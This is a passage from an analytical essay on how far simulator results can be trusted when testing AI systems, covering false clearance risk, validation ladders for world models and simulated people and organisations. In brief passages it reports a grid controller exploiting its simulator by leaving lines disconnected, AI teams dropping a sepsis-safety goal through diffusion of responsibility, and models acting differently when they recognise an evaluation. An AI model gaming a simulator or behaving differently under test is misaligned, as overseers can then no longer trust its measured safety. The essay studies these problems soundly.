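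Sargent prefers that a model's users or an independent team, rather than its developers, decide whether it is valid. He calls the probability of accepting an invalid model the "model user's risk" and thinks it must stay small. Some organisations go further and accredit simulators. Sargent's earlier *Verification and Validation of Simulation Models* (2003) defines accreditation as establishing, through a specified process, that a model meets specified criteria. Accreditation is only as good as those criteria. If they cover only line loadings, it gives no reason to believe the simulator's predictions about neighbours.

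A realistic appearance is limited evidence that a simulator is valid, though it is one of the qualities people often treat as a sign of validity. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of AI agents that act in the physical world, cites a benchmark in which the visual quality of simulators learned from data was only weakly to moderately related to their usefulness.

Average accuracy is much better evidence, but it doesn't show whether a particular pass will hold in reality. *Genie Sim Benchmark* (2026) compared robots' scores in simulation and in reality over 22 combinations of robot and task, and found a correlation of 0.97. That is strong enough that anyone choosing between two robot controllers could reasonably rely on it. But a robot could succeed in 90 of 100 scenarios in the simulator and in 90 of the same 100 in reality, and those averages wouldn't show whether it failed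 in the same ten scenarios both times. If it did, every simulated pass is correct. If the failures are unrelated, about nine of the 90 simulated passes will fail in reality.

### The admissibility ladder

The problem is worse when the simulator is itself an AI system. Researchers have begun to test driving software with world models, which are programs that learn from recordings, such as dashcam footage, to generate what happens next when a vehicle or robot takes a given action. Engineers can inspect the equations in a conventional simulator and compare them with measurements, but a world model contains only what it learned from its recordings. If those recordings show human drivers, the model has little data for predicting what happens when the software under test does something that human drivers rarely do.

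Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* that a world model should be validated before it is used to judge anything. They propose five levels of validation, and a model must satisfy each level before it can reach the next.

| Level | What the level establishes | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| L0, generation quality | The simulated world looks plausible | Measures of video quality |
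| L1, action-robust | The world responds to actions, and different actions have different consequences | Simulated runs that vary systematically with the commanded action |
| L2, envelope-declared | Results hold within a declared operating envelope (the conditions to which the claims apply) and for a limited time | Checks against real behaviour, a stated time limit, and a mechanism that detects and refuses inputs from outside the envelope |
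| L3, failure-attributable | Testers can tell whether the simulator or the tested system caused a failure | Known signs of failure outside the envelope, and a procedure for separating the two causes |
| L4, verdict-transfer-validated | Within the envelope, good results in the simulator predict good results in reality | A measured correlation between simulated and real outcomes |

L0 and L1 don't establish whether a pass is correct. A simulated car could turn left on command every time but still turn in a way no real car can.

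Oefinger and colleagues tried the lower levels on two driving world models, Vista (2024) and Epona (2025). They used 400 clips, each paired with a command for one of eight manoeuvres, and a separate program estimated which manoeuvre the generated video showed. Vista had the better images but followed commands less accurately, so a developer who chose a test simulator by its images would have chosen the wrong one. On the standard measure of distance from real video, where lower is better, Vista scored 151 and Epona 159; on a variant more sensitive to motion, they scored 52 and 86. But Vista carried out the commanded manoeuvre in only 33 per cent of clips, compared with 54 per cent for Epona (chance would give 12.5 per cent). Vista's path was off by 4.6 metres on average and Epona's by 2.4, and their average errors stayed within half a lane's width for 1.6 and 3.2 seconds respectively.

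Two models are enough to show that image quality and obedience to commands don't always go together, but too few to show how often this happens. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because the Vista videos came from an existing benchmark while the researchers generated Epona's themselves. Neither model got further than part of L2, because the researchers compared its movements with the commands and not with measured physics. They also say that nobody has tested whether the five levels are sufficient or in the right order.

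Grid2Op and Flatland are not world models, so L0 hardly matters for them, but L1 is useful. When the switching assistant splits a substation in its simulator, the power flows respond correctly. The neighbouring grid does not respond, because it is modelled as a fixed load. The simulator therefore reaches L1 for electricity but not for the neighbouring control room. A reviewer can establish this by reading the configuration, without a live trial.

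L4 matters most for deployment, but the ladder's requirement at this level is too weak. Simulated and real outcomes can be highly correlated even if some passes are dangerously wrong, as the example with the two sets of ten failures showed. The company also needs to know how often a pass in simulation is followed by a failure in the real system.

### Verdict fidelity and false clearance risk

Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, define two quantities for this. Let $x$ be a scenario drawn from a declared mix of scenarios, and $\phi$ the property under test, for example "the line stays within its limit for ten minutes". $V_Q^\phi(x)$ is the result in the simulator and $V_T^\phi(x)$ the result in the real system. Verdict fidelity is the probability that they agree:

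$$\mathrm{VF}_\phi = \Pr\left[V_Q^\phi(x) = V_T^\phi(x)\right]$$

A false clearance is a pass in simulation followed by a failure of the same property in the real system. False clearance risk is the probability of a real failure given a simulated pass:

$$\mathrm{FCR}_\phi = \Pr\left[V_T^\phi(x) = \text{fail} \mid V_Q^\phi(x) = \text{pass}\right]$$

A test can end in "abstain" instead of pass or fail, for instance when a sensor is not working. Neither formula includes abstentions, but the researchers count and publish them. Otherwise a tester could get excellent figures by quietly dropping every case that was hard to measure.

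Verdict fidelity can be high simply because dangerous scenarios are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 scenarios are dangerous in reality, and the simulator correctly fails 50 of them but wrongly fails 50 harmless ones. It agrees with reality in 99 per cent of scenarios, and its false clearance risk is 50 out of 9,900, or about 0.5 per cent, yet it misses 50 per cent of the dangerous scenarios. A vendor could truthfully advertise any of these figures. *When the World Is the Test Suite* warns against confusing the share of passes that are wrong (here 0.5 per cent) with the usual false-positive rate, which is the share of real failures that got a pass (here 50 per cent).

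### The experiment with household lights

Zhan and colleagues ran matched trials in SimuHome, a public smart-home simulator, and in a real home with ordinary smart lights and door sensors. They sent the same commands to both and graded both runs on the same properties. They used a camera, independent of the home's software, to check whether a light had changed. Before using the camera's readings to support a pass or a fail, they required the difference in brightness between "on" and "off" to be at least 20 times the normal variation. They discarded one early session because the camera's exposure drifted, and two others because dusk or midday light made the readings unreliable.

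All 240 light trials in the main calibration passed in simulation. The number of false passes depends on how success is defined. The table also includes later trials in which a door sensor switched a lamp on or off, and a set in which an AI planner chose the actions.

| Trials with a prior pass | Completion report wrong | Reported state wrong | Camera showed wrong state | Wrong once settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
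| Lights, 240 | 240 | 20 | 42 | 0 |
| Door sensor and lamp, 36 | Not assessed | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Door sensor and lamp, repeat, 96 | Not assessed | 41 | 31 | 0 |
| AI planner, 32 | 32 | 4 | 12 | 0 |

For the same 240 trials, the false clearance risk was 100 per cent, 8 per cent, 17.5 per cent or zero. The 42 failures on camera all happened within a second of a command to switch a light off, probably because the lamps dim gradually. In a pilot, the researchers ran five held-out trials in which they checked the light a tenth of a second after the "off" command. The simulator had passed all five and the home's software usually agreed, but the camera showed that the light was still on in all five and went off a little later.

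The 42 failures are partly an artefact of checking too early, and a lamp that glows for an extra quarter of a second harms nobody. But they show that "the light is off" is incomplete as a success criterion until it includes a time. The choice of time also matters within the simulator. SimuHome reports that waiting three seconds before checking raises one agent's success rate at gradual changes of lighting from 44 to 62 per cent. Some delays in the real home were also much longer. After someone switched on a television by other means, the software continued to report the old state for more than two and a half minutes.

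The researchers next tried to predict which passes would fail. They sorted their calibration data (1,070 simulated passes with usable real results) by property, by the type of device connection, and by details such as whether the command was "on" or "off". If $k$ of the $n$ passes in a class had failed, they forecast a risk of

$$\hat r = \frac{k + \tfrac12}{n + 1}$$

for new cases of that class. The added half keeps the forecast from ever being exactly zero: no failures in 240 passes gives 0.2 per cent. They then fixed the forecasts and tested them on the physical door-sensor trials, which they had not measured before. The prior passes here came from the home's real software connected to virtual devices, so these trials test the step from software to hardware and not the step from SimuHome to the home.

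In the three original sessions, the forecasts had a Brier score of 0.111. This is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened (0 or 1), so lower is better. A cruder version that ignored details such as on or off scored 0.162, and believing every pass scored 0.191. In eight repeat sessions with controlled lighting, the figures were 0.088, 0.200 and 0.317. The detailed forecasts beat the cruder ones in all eleven sessions, but a simple table of how long each device usually takes scored 0.034 and beat the detailed forecasts in seven of the eight repeats. When nothing changes, measuring your own equipment and looking up the answer seems hard to beat. All eleven sessions took place in one home, and six of the eight repeats produced exactly the same sequence of results, so the repeats amount to fewer than eight independent confirmations.

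### A second simulator

Zhan and colleagues found that requiring a pass in two simulators, as is often suggested, reduced the false clearance risk on camera only slightly, from 18.75 to 17.5 per cent. They ran the scenarios from 160 of the real light trials in a second public simulator, S5-HES, which agreed with SimuHome whenever both gave a result. The risk fell only because S5-HES works in steps of a tenth of a second and could not assess the 40 fastest checks. Neither simulator reproduced the delay of the real lamps, so their agreement was not evidence that either was right.

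Pairing a simple simulator with a more detailed one can reveal failures that the simple one misses. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) paired simple driving simulators, which assume perfect knowledge of obstacles or simplify the physics, with detailed ones. The pairs agreed in 78.5 per cent of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3 per cent for the other. Most of the agreement was on harmless scenarios, and the driving system failed in both simulators in only 1.7 per cent of all cases. Some scenarios had passed in the simple simulator but had not been run in the detailed one. When the researchers ran a sample of these in the detailed simulator, 20 per cent failed in an emergency-braking test and 16 per cent in a motorway test.

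Sorokin and colleagues used this to decide where to use computing time, and found 2.1 times as many failures as with the detailed simulator alone. That is a good reason to use two simulators to find faults. But they ran no real trials, and a fault that both simulators leave out stays hidden. If the switching assistant's company bought a second grid simulator with better line physics but the same fixed load at the border, it would learn nothing about the neighbour.

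### From lamps to power lines and trains

The rates from the lamp experiment do not apply to infrastructure, or even to other homes. Two further sites, an office and a second home, had no false clearances in 200 trials on the properties that the researchers could assess there (the cameras were too slow to check the sub-second effects). At both sites, the software reported a relay's new state only after the device had confirmed it. A grid company can still ask whether its control system displays a circuit breaker as open when someone sends the command or when the breaker confirms it. A simulator that updates instantly will hide the difference.

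These systems can also be checked against independent measurements. For a line overload, the measurement could come from a current sensor at the far end of the line, in the neighbour's substation, which does not share a data link with the system under test. For a train dispatching assistant, it could come from the track equipment that detects the train's position, since a dispatcher's screen may show a route as set while the train is still at the platform.

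In the home, the only problem was short delays, and every light ended up in the right state. On a grid, however, the result can look fine at first and then deteriorate. If the neighbouring operator opens a line three minutes after the substation split, a check after one minute will record a pass for a line that ends up at 108 per cent. Delays can also cause failures themselves, because a line that stays overloaded for too long will trip even if the remedy is on its way.

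Lamps do not react to each other and have no operators, so the experiment contains no information about how well simulated people resemble real ones. It also depended on being able to switch a light off hundreds of times, and no grid company will overload a line that often. Even in the home, matching was sometimes difficult. One AI agent carried out the intended actions in only 23 of 32 trials, and runs can be compared only when their actions are the same. An operator who modifies half of the switching assistant's proposals would cause the same problem.

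### Why more simulated passes stop helping

The probability of a real failure has two parts, one from scenarios that pass in the simulator and one from scenarios that fail there:

$$P(\text{real failure}) = P(\text{sim pass}) \times \mathrm{FCR} + P(\text{sim fail}) \times P(\text{real failure} \mid \text{sim fail})$$

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, give real numbers for every term, though for a self-driving car. The car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed hesitantly, and a run counted as unsafe if the centres of the two came within 2.5 metres. In a digital twin of a Californian test track, 2 per cent of 1,294 scenarios were unsafe. The researchers then ran seven of the scenarios on the real track with a dummy pedestrian, 23 times in total. Of the 15 runs that had passed in simulation, one was unsafe. Of the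 eight that had failed, five were unsafe, including a collision. This gives

$$0.98 \times \tfrac{1}{15} + 0.02 \times \tfrac{5}{8} \approx 0.065 + 0.013 = 0.078,$$

or nearly 8 per cent, and more than four fifths of it comes from scenarios that passed.

The 8 per cent is only an illustration. Fremont and colleagues picked the scenarios by hand and included some close to the known failures, so the 15 runs are not a random sample of passes, and they are far too few to give a precise rate. The single false clearance does show that a comfortable margin in the simulator does not guarantee one on the track. The car kept 5.85 metres away in the simulator, more than in one of the scenarios the researchers regarded as robustly safe, but came within 1.94 metres on the track.

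Now take the switching assistant, again with invented numbers. One in 10,000 of its consequential proposals fails in the simulator, half of those would also be dangerous in reality, and one pass in 1,000 is a false clearance. The probability that a proposal is dangerous is then

$$0.9999 \times 0.001 + 0.0001 \times 0.5 \approx 0.00105.$$

With 3,650 consequential proposals a year, that is about 3.8 dangerous ones. If the developers fix every simulated failure but the false clearance risk stays the same, the probability falls to 0.001, or 3.65 dangerous proposals a year. The fixes prevent only one dangerous proposal every five or six years, and the probability is still ten times the one in 10,000 claimed in the assurance case.

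This does not depend on the particular numbers. Write $f$ for the share of simulated failures, $c$ for the false clearance risk, and $r$ for the chance that a simulated failure is also a real one. Then

$$P(\text{real failure}) = (1-f)\,c + f\,r = c + f\,(r-c).$$

If a simulated failure is at least as bad a sign as a simulated pass ($r \ge c$), the result is at least $c$. From a million further passes, the company could conclude that $f$ is tiny, but it would still need real outcomes to measure $c$. If the company screens each proposal in the simulator and shows operators only those that pass, the share of these that are dangerous is exactly $c$.

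The false clearance risk can rise even as the simulator score improves, because developers who choose between versions by score will tend to keep those that exploit the simulator's errors. An example is the grid controller that left lines disconnected because doing so stopped the simulated attacks. A figure for $c$ therefore applies only to the version of the assistant and the mix of scenarios used to estimate it.

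It does help to find out where the false clearances occur. Suppose they are all among the 5 per cent of proposals that push power into the neighbour's grid, and 2 per cent of the passes in that group are false. The overall rate is still one in 1,000, since 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. But the company now knows that all the false clearances are among about 180 proposals a year, and it can require a phone call to the neighbour before anyone carries out those proposals. Zhan and colleagues sort their results by property and type of connection for much the same reason, and their method ends with a decision to clear a class of cases, abstain, or escalate it.

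A few real trials can also make many simulated ones more useful. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes SureSim, which combines many simulated runs with a few paired real trials to estimate real performance with a margin of error. The simulated runs improve the estimate more when they better predict the real results in those pairs. The review also notes that most results for AI agents that control robots by writing code lack paired real trials, and it recommends that researchers report whether they have any.

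### "It passed in a validated simulator, so it is safe to deploy"

Spelled out, this argument needs at least six premises:

1. The simulator is valid for this use.
2. A pass means that the right property held at the right time.
3. The company will deploy the system that it tested.
4. What passes in the simulator also passes in reality.
5. The simulated scenarios cover what will happen in live use.
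6. The remaining risk is acceptable.

The usual objection to the claim that a simulator is valid is that it was validated for something else, such as line loadings. A developer can answer this by stating a narrow purpose and keeping to it, as the BluebirdDT team did for its digital twin of UK airspace. The argument then holds, but its conclusion is narrower. A simulator that is valid for loadings supports the claim that the assistant calculates loadings correctly, which is worth knowing but falls far short of showing that the assistant is safe to deploy.

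A system can also pass a test that measures the wrong thing. A competition score combines operating costs with renewable energy, so a grid operator cannot use it to tell whether a line will trip. This is probably the easiest problem to fix. The company can define separate properties, specify when to check each one, and rerun the old scenarios overnight.

The deployed system can differ from the tested one, as it did when the grid controller's sensitivity factors went stale on the competition platform. Fremont and colleagues also found that repeating an identical simulation gave noticeably different paths, apparently because of timing in the driving software. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act physically, argues that nobody can presume old evidence still applies after a material change. After an update, a company can repeat thousands of simulated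 tests far more easily than a live trial, but it would still have to repeat some of the comparisons between simulation and the real system.

Some evidence supports the transfer from simulator to reality. Of the 15 track runs that had passed in simulation, 14 were safe, and simulated robot scores followed real ones closely. Testers can also build in a margin, for example by counting a proposal as a pass only if the line ends up below 90 per cent of its limit. A margin deals well with small errors in the physics, but not with a neighbour who adds 17 percentage points to the line's loading by opening another line. The favourable results also come from settings where nobody else was making decisions; the pedestrian on the test track was a dummy on a pulley. Transfer to reality therefore remains the weakest premise in the case for the switching assistant, and only real outcomes can strengthen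 it.

The strongest argument for simulation is its coverage. Developers can simulate only what they think of, but a live trial covers only what happens while it is running, and nobody may cause a double line failure on a winter evening to see how the assistant copes. If the company relied on live experience alone, it would have no evidence about how the assistant handles such a failure until one occurred. Simulation also takes far less time and labour. Fremont and colleagues needed about eight people for half a day to set up the track, and another half day for some 25 runs. They used simulated failures to decide which track runs were worth the effort, and more than half of the runs based on those failures were unsafe.

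Dangerous states are the ones with the least real data to check the simulator against. Sargent notes that high confidence in a model is usually not possible when nobody can observe the system's behaviour. The best reason to trust the simulator anyway is that the laws governing power flow do not change during an emergency, and grid companies can replay recordings of past disturbances. This is convincing for the electricity, but much less so for what a stressed operator in the next control room will do. It seems reasonable to let a simulated failure in a dangerous state stop a deployment, but to give a simulated pass in the same state only modest weight.

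No simulator can settle whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Critics may say that 3.8 dangerous proposals a year is too many. The company could reply that its operators already make mistakes without the assistant. If one in 500 of their consequential decisions were dangerous, they would make 7.3 dangerous decisions a year. An assistant with a false clearance risk of one in 1,000 might then be an improvement, particularly if operators caught some of its bad proposals. To use this reply, the company would first have to measure the operators' own rate, using the same definition of "dangerous" and the same mix of situations.

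## Simulated people and organisations compared with real ones

The switching assistant's company could improve its simulator by replacing the fixed load at the border with a simulated neighbouring control room, but it would then have to decide how that control room behaves. Power flows follow known equations, but nobody has an equation for the neighbour's operator, and writing one is hard for several reasons.

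Real people adapt to the assistant. If it often pushes power across the border in the early evening, the neighbour's operators will notice after a few weeks and may start opening a line in advance. Records from before the assistant arrived do not contain this behaviour. People also have private information. The neighbour may know that a transformer is running hot, but may have commercial or security reasons not to say so. Each side also pursues its own aims, so the cheapest solution for both grids together can seem unfavourable to one of them. Finally, an operator who causes a real blackout faces an inquiry, and so may be more cautious at work than in a game.

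Grid research has mostly left these parties out. According to *MARL2Grid-TR*, a benchmark developed with transmission operators on RTE's simulation platform, earlier work concentrated on single agents even though control of a real grid is often decentralised. The benchmark divides the substations and generators among several agents and lets testers limit what each one observes, which is a first step towards modelling private information.

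### Four kinds of stand-in

| Stand-in | How testers make it | What it can get right | Where it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted rules | An engineer writes down what the party does in each situation | Fixed procedures, such as an agreed order of phone calls | Situations the engineer did not foresee; an AI can learn to exploit the rules |
| Copies of the trained agent | The agent practises with itself or with earlier versions | Competent, consistent partners | People have different habits |
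| Models fitted to recorded behaviour | A program learns from logs what people did in each state | Typical behaviour in common situations | Rare situations, and reactions to an AI that was absent from the logs |
| Language models playing people | The tester describes a person and a situation in words and asks for a decision | Messages, explanations, situations without a script | Too little variety, and sometimes too little reaction to new information |

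Grid2Op's opponent is a scripted stand-in for a real attacker, and an AI can exploit such a script. One competition controller did so by keeping lines disconnected to stop the attacks. The evidence on the other three comes mostly from games and surveys.

### The Overcooked experiments

In the video game Overcooked, players share a kitchen and have to coordinate to serve meals. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified version for two cooks in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and deliver it for 20 points.

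Some of the best game-playing programs of the time had learned by self-play, or practising against copies of themselves. Carroll and colleagues argued that this works in competitive games because a program that plans for its opponent's best move does no worse than expected if the opponent makes a mistake. In their example, it scores 7 points instead of the expected 3. They argued that this protection is missing in cooperative games, where a program that relies on its partner's best move loses points when the partner does something else. In the cooperative version of their example, the program scores 1 point instead of the expected 8.

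To test this, they trained some agents without any human data, by self-play or within a population of other agents. They trained another agent with a model of human play. The human data were recordings of pairs of people playing about 16 games on each of five kitchen layouts. Half of the recordings were used to fit this model, and the other half to fit a second human model, which served as the test partner. The agents trained without human data scored very well with copies of themselves but much worse with the test partner. The agent trained with a human model did far better with that partner.

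Sixty people recruited online then each played with one of the agents. The agent trained with the human model performed best in three layouts and about as well as the best alternative in the other two. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents used only the top one, and waited for the person to deliver its soup while the person was filling the other pot. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they would only go round one way, and kept bumping into the person until the person gave way.

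The difference between the agents was smaller with people than with the simulated partner. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people worked out during the game how to get an inflexible agent to perform, which the fitted model could not do. Simulated partners can therefore make an agent look better or worse than it is. The self-play agent looked too good when tested with copies of itself and too bad when tested with a human model that never adapts. The second error also matters, because an operator who has to work around an assistant's behaviour has less attention left for the grid.

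These results are now mostly of historical interest. *OvercookedV2* (2025) found that even the 2019 agent trained with a human model can get stuck in the simplest kitchen if a player leaves plates on several counters. It may stand in a corner, or pick up and put down the same onion. An agent that has practised only with score-maximising partners can also spoil the plans of a player with other aims. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a player who dislikes onions and makes tomato soup, although this takes many extra moves.

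Later researchers made the practice partners more varied. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people tried four agents in the ring-shaped kitchen. Only the agent trained on deliberately different conventions beat people's average score with an expert human partner.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied both the partners and the kitchens with which an agent trained. They first trained six agents by self-play in randomly generated kitchens and kept early, middle and late versions of each, so that the pool contained both weak and strong partners. A new agent then learned to cook with this pool and to predict the next state of the kitchen, which is difficult without anticipating the partner. When 73 people played with this agent and five others in two kitchens, it had the highest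 average score, and people rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating. It had not trained in either kitchen, though four of the other agents had.

The new agent learned without any human recordings, so self-play is a much better basis for cooperation than the 2019 results suggested, as long as the copies differ enough. Carroll and colleagues had guessed that training across many kitchens might have this effect. But the evidence that the agent works with people came from tests with human players. Overcooked also leaves out much of what makes a neighbouring control room difficult, because both cooks see the whole kitchen, share one score and have no career at stake.

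### Language models in the role of people

A language model can simulate a dispatcher without a script, writing the dispatcher's message and giving reasons for it. The best evidence on how closely its behaviour matches that of real people comes from surveys and social experiments.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested language-model copies of individual people. (The paper calls these copies "digital twins", but they are unrelated to digital twins of a grid or an airspace.) Each copy received its person's answers to more than 500 questions. The researchers then asked the people and their copies new questions in 19 studies, which measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article.

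| Source of the answers | Accuracy (1 = identical answers) | Correlation with the real people |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Language model, no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Language model, demographic information only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Language model, over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The copies' accuracy of 75 per cent is only 12 percentage points above the 63 per cent that random answers get. The correlation, which measures how well the copies reproduce differences between people, is low at 0.197. The copies' average answer to a question was typically about as far off as the average of a random sample of ten people. They also varied less than people do, which matters for safety tests because an operator who reacts unusually may cause more trouble than the average one.

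Simulated copies of people seem to do better when they are based on long interviews. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites a study by Park and colleagues that measured how well each copy matched a person's answers, relative to how consistently the person repeated those answers two weeks later. On this measure, copies based on interviews scored 83 per cent on a general social survey and 66 per cent in economic games, where people make decisions about money. Control-room decisions are arguably closer to the games than to the survey.

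It matters even more that a simulated neighbour reacts as people do when something changes. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) re-examined GPT-4's predictions for 70 survey experiments. Predicted and actual effects were strongly correlated (0.81 over 156 comparisons). The paper counted a prediction as a match if it was statistically equivalent to the human effect, within a fifth of a standard deviation. GPT-4 had 58 matches, while always predicting "no effect" would have had 72, because many of the real effects were small. GPT-4 did match 16 effects that the "no effect" forecast missed. A simulation that ignored the treatment would have matched only one or two of those by chance, so GPT-4's predictions captured something about how people react.

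The researchers also gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the questionnaires from two published experiments on climate change, in which people learned how many others support action. The model matched three of the four human effects on people's intentions, but a prediction of no effect would have matched all four. The information shifted real participants' beliefs about what other people think by 0.351 standard deviations, but shifted simulated participants' beliefs by only 0.065. The model also recognised one of the two experiments every time the researchers asked. A model familiar with a published study could match its results by recalling them rather than simulating people's reactions, though here the model did not reproduce the published figure.

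The same problem arises when validating a simulated control room. Suppose the logs contain 1,000 overloads near the border, and the real neighbour acted within ten minutes in 50 of them. A simulated neighbour that never acts, equivalent to a fixed load at the border, matches the log in 95 per cent of cases. A more realistic one that acts 50 times, but at the right moment in only ten of them, is wrong in 80 cases and matches in 92 per cent, so it scores lower on overall agreement. The company should instead report how many of the 50 real reactions the simulated neighbour predicted, and how many it predicted that did not happen.

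### RAND's simulated grid

The research organisation RAND used scripted stand-ins to study what happens when many grid operators acquire AI. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025) adapts an existing model with two types of operator. Generators decide how much power to produce and bear the cost of producing it. Load aggregators decide how much power to consume on behalf of customers and benefit from that consumption. Every operator incurs a penalty if production and consumption do not match. Overall performance is measured as the total benefits minus the costs and the penalty.

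At each step, one randomly chosen operator may change its decision, unless a network fault has cut it off. It picks option $a$ with probability

$$\Pr(a) = \frac{e^{T u(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{T u(a')}},$$

where $u(a)$ is the operator's payoff and a larger $T$ makes the best option more likely. Bad options remain possible but become rare. Operators with AI can choose from every possible option, while operators without it can choose only options close to their current decision.

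Tapia and colleagues gave this ability to one, three, six, ten or twelve operators of each type, and ran each setting 50 times for 1,000 steps. They also gave it to six operators of one type only. With one or three adopters of each type, performance rose steadily to near its maximum. With six or more, the grid improved faster at first, but a growing number of runs fell into a much worse state. In the researchers' version of the original model, where every operator has the full range of options, no run returned from that state.

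An operator with every option available will occasionally make a very bad choice that the next operator may be unable to compensate for, while one limited to nearby options can make only small mistakes. In an invented example, the full range includes one disastrous option with a probability of about one in 1,100 of being chosen at each step. If every operator can choose it, a run of 1,000 steps has a 60 per cent chance of at least one disaster. If only one operator in twelve can, the chance falls to about 7 per cent.

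Only this capability caused the slip. The researchers also tested AI that lets operators decide more often, keeps them connected during faults, or makes them more likely to pick the best option, and none of these had the same effect. Runs in which all operators were restricted to nearby options were stable, but ended up worse than runs with a few AI adopters.

The finding depends heavily on how the model defines AI. Operators with AI follow the same formula as those without it, but have a longer list of options. A real tool that considers more options would presumably also be better at rejecting terrible ones, but the main runs varied one capability at a time. The model also omits overloaded lines and cascading failures, and Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce the results of the model they started from. They present their findings as suggestions for further research. The simulated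 operators do not interpret each other's moves, and those without AI keep the system steady. RAND's popular account loosely describes simulations of "a working power grid" in which operators without AI struggled to make sense of the others' moves.

It is reasonable to infer that a successful trial with one AI-equipped control room does not show what will happen with twelve, so the declared operating envelope should state how many control rooms will use the AI.

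### Teams of AI agents

Two studies from late 2026 used commercial language models instead of formulas. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, one acting as project manager and eight as programmers. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the result showed which goal the agent or team had sacrificed.

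With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of five Claude models, the teams' programs caught a share of the sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's did. For the other four models, the gap ranged from 1 to 36 points. In a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. A test of one agent is therefore weak evidence of how a team of the same agents will perform, as is a good team result on a different task.

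Much of the gap in the sepsis task came from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to someone else. Teams were less likely than the single agent to test the finished program on real data or to fix a danger that a member had found. When Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for these behaviours, the single agent's advantage shrank by 84 per cent. The link was much weaker in the recommender task. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to appoint one agent as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first.

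Those teams shared a goal, whereas in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) each agent served its own user and the users competed, which is closer to the situation of two grid companies. The study compared these teams with a coordinator, a single agent that served every user. The figures below are for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and the team members could message each other.

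| Setting | Measure | Coordinator (Opus 5 / Sonnet 5) | One agent per user (Opus 5 / Sonnet 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | Value of finished work, % of the optimum | 64 / 32 | 30 / 12 |
| Programmers sharing a release deadline | Value of merged work, % of the best plan | 92 / 93 | 81 / 78 |
| Clinic with a full calendar, patient facts spread over several calls | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked, % | 85 / 60 | 70 / 45 |

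In a fourth setting, personal assistants arranged shared meals and trips, and one user had a special request. The coordinator fulfilled it about twice as often as the teams did. In at least 94 per cent of the team runs that ended in an order or booking, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed it. But that agent often committed before reading its messages, so it had seen the request in time in only 47 to 67 per cent of runs. In reruns of failed Opus 5 runs that blocked ordering until the agent had read everything, 73 per cent kept the request, compared with 46 per cent in reruns without the block. The same failure could occur between two control rooms if the neighbour's assistant announced that it would open a line, but the message arrived when the switching assistant was already proposing the substation split.

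Being able to write to each other did not always help the agents. In the clinic, those that could only leave notes in the shared records often did as well or better. Clear instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' results from 71 to 95 per cent across all the clinic scenarios, above the coordinator's 84 per cent.

All of these results are simulated, as are RAND's, but some are closer to reality than others. RAND's operators are formulas, while the agents in the two team studies are the kind of software that companies deploy, so only their surroundings are artificial. The team studies are decent evidence about how such models behave in groups, but hardly any about human organisations, which have licences, shift handovers and (as on the grid) rules that settle in advance who leads. A company that wants to know how its assistant would work with a neighbouring company's could run the two together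 in one simulator, if the neighbour agreed to share its software.

### When the other party knows that it is a test

Even real operators don't behave in exercises exactly as they do in live operation. An operator who enters a training simulator knows that something will go wrong within the hour and that an instructor may be watching. Neither is usually true on a quiet night shift. Exercises therefore probably overstate how fast operators notice a problem. They may also understate how cautious operators are, because a bold switching action in a simulator can't harm real customers. Staff in the neighbouring control room will also answer the phone sooner during a joint exercise they have known about for a month.

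A company can only sometimes keep the test secret, partly because of the AI Act's consent rule for live tests. It can at least estimate the size of the effect by comparing behaviour recorded in both settings, such as how long the neighbour takes to answer a call in exercises and on ordinary days.

Researchers have found that some AI models can also recognise when they are being evaluated, and may then behave differently than in ordinary use. This hardly concerns a switching assistant that only runs a fixed optimisation, but it matters if language models take part on either side of the border. Crude stand-ins could make the problem worse, since a neighbouring control room that never asks questions is fairly good evidence that no real operators are there.

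Hiding the purpose of a test from a language model that is playing a person also has drawbacks. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) points out that the model may miss what the experiment is about if it isn't told the design, but may react to the set-up itself if it is. In both cases the experimenter measures an effect on the model, which may differ from the effect on people.

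### Conditions for relying on simulated societies

Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, discuss what should happen before governments rely on simulated populations. They see a basic obstacle to validating forecasts of this kind, which is that nobody can observe the outcome of a policy that was never adopted. They also worry about misuse, because a model that predicts how a crowd will flee could help an attacker as well as a rescue service. They propose three preconditions:

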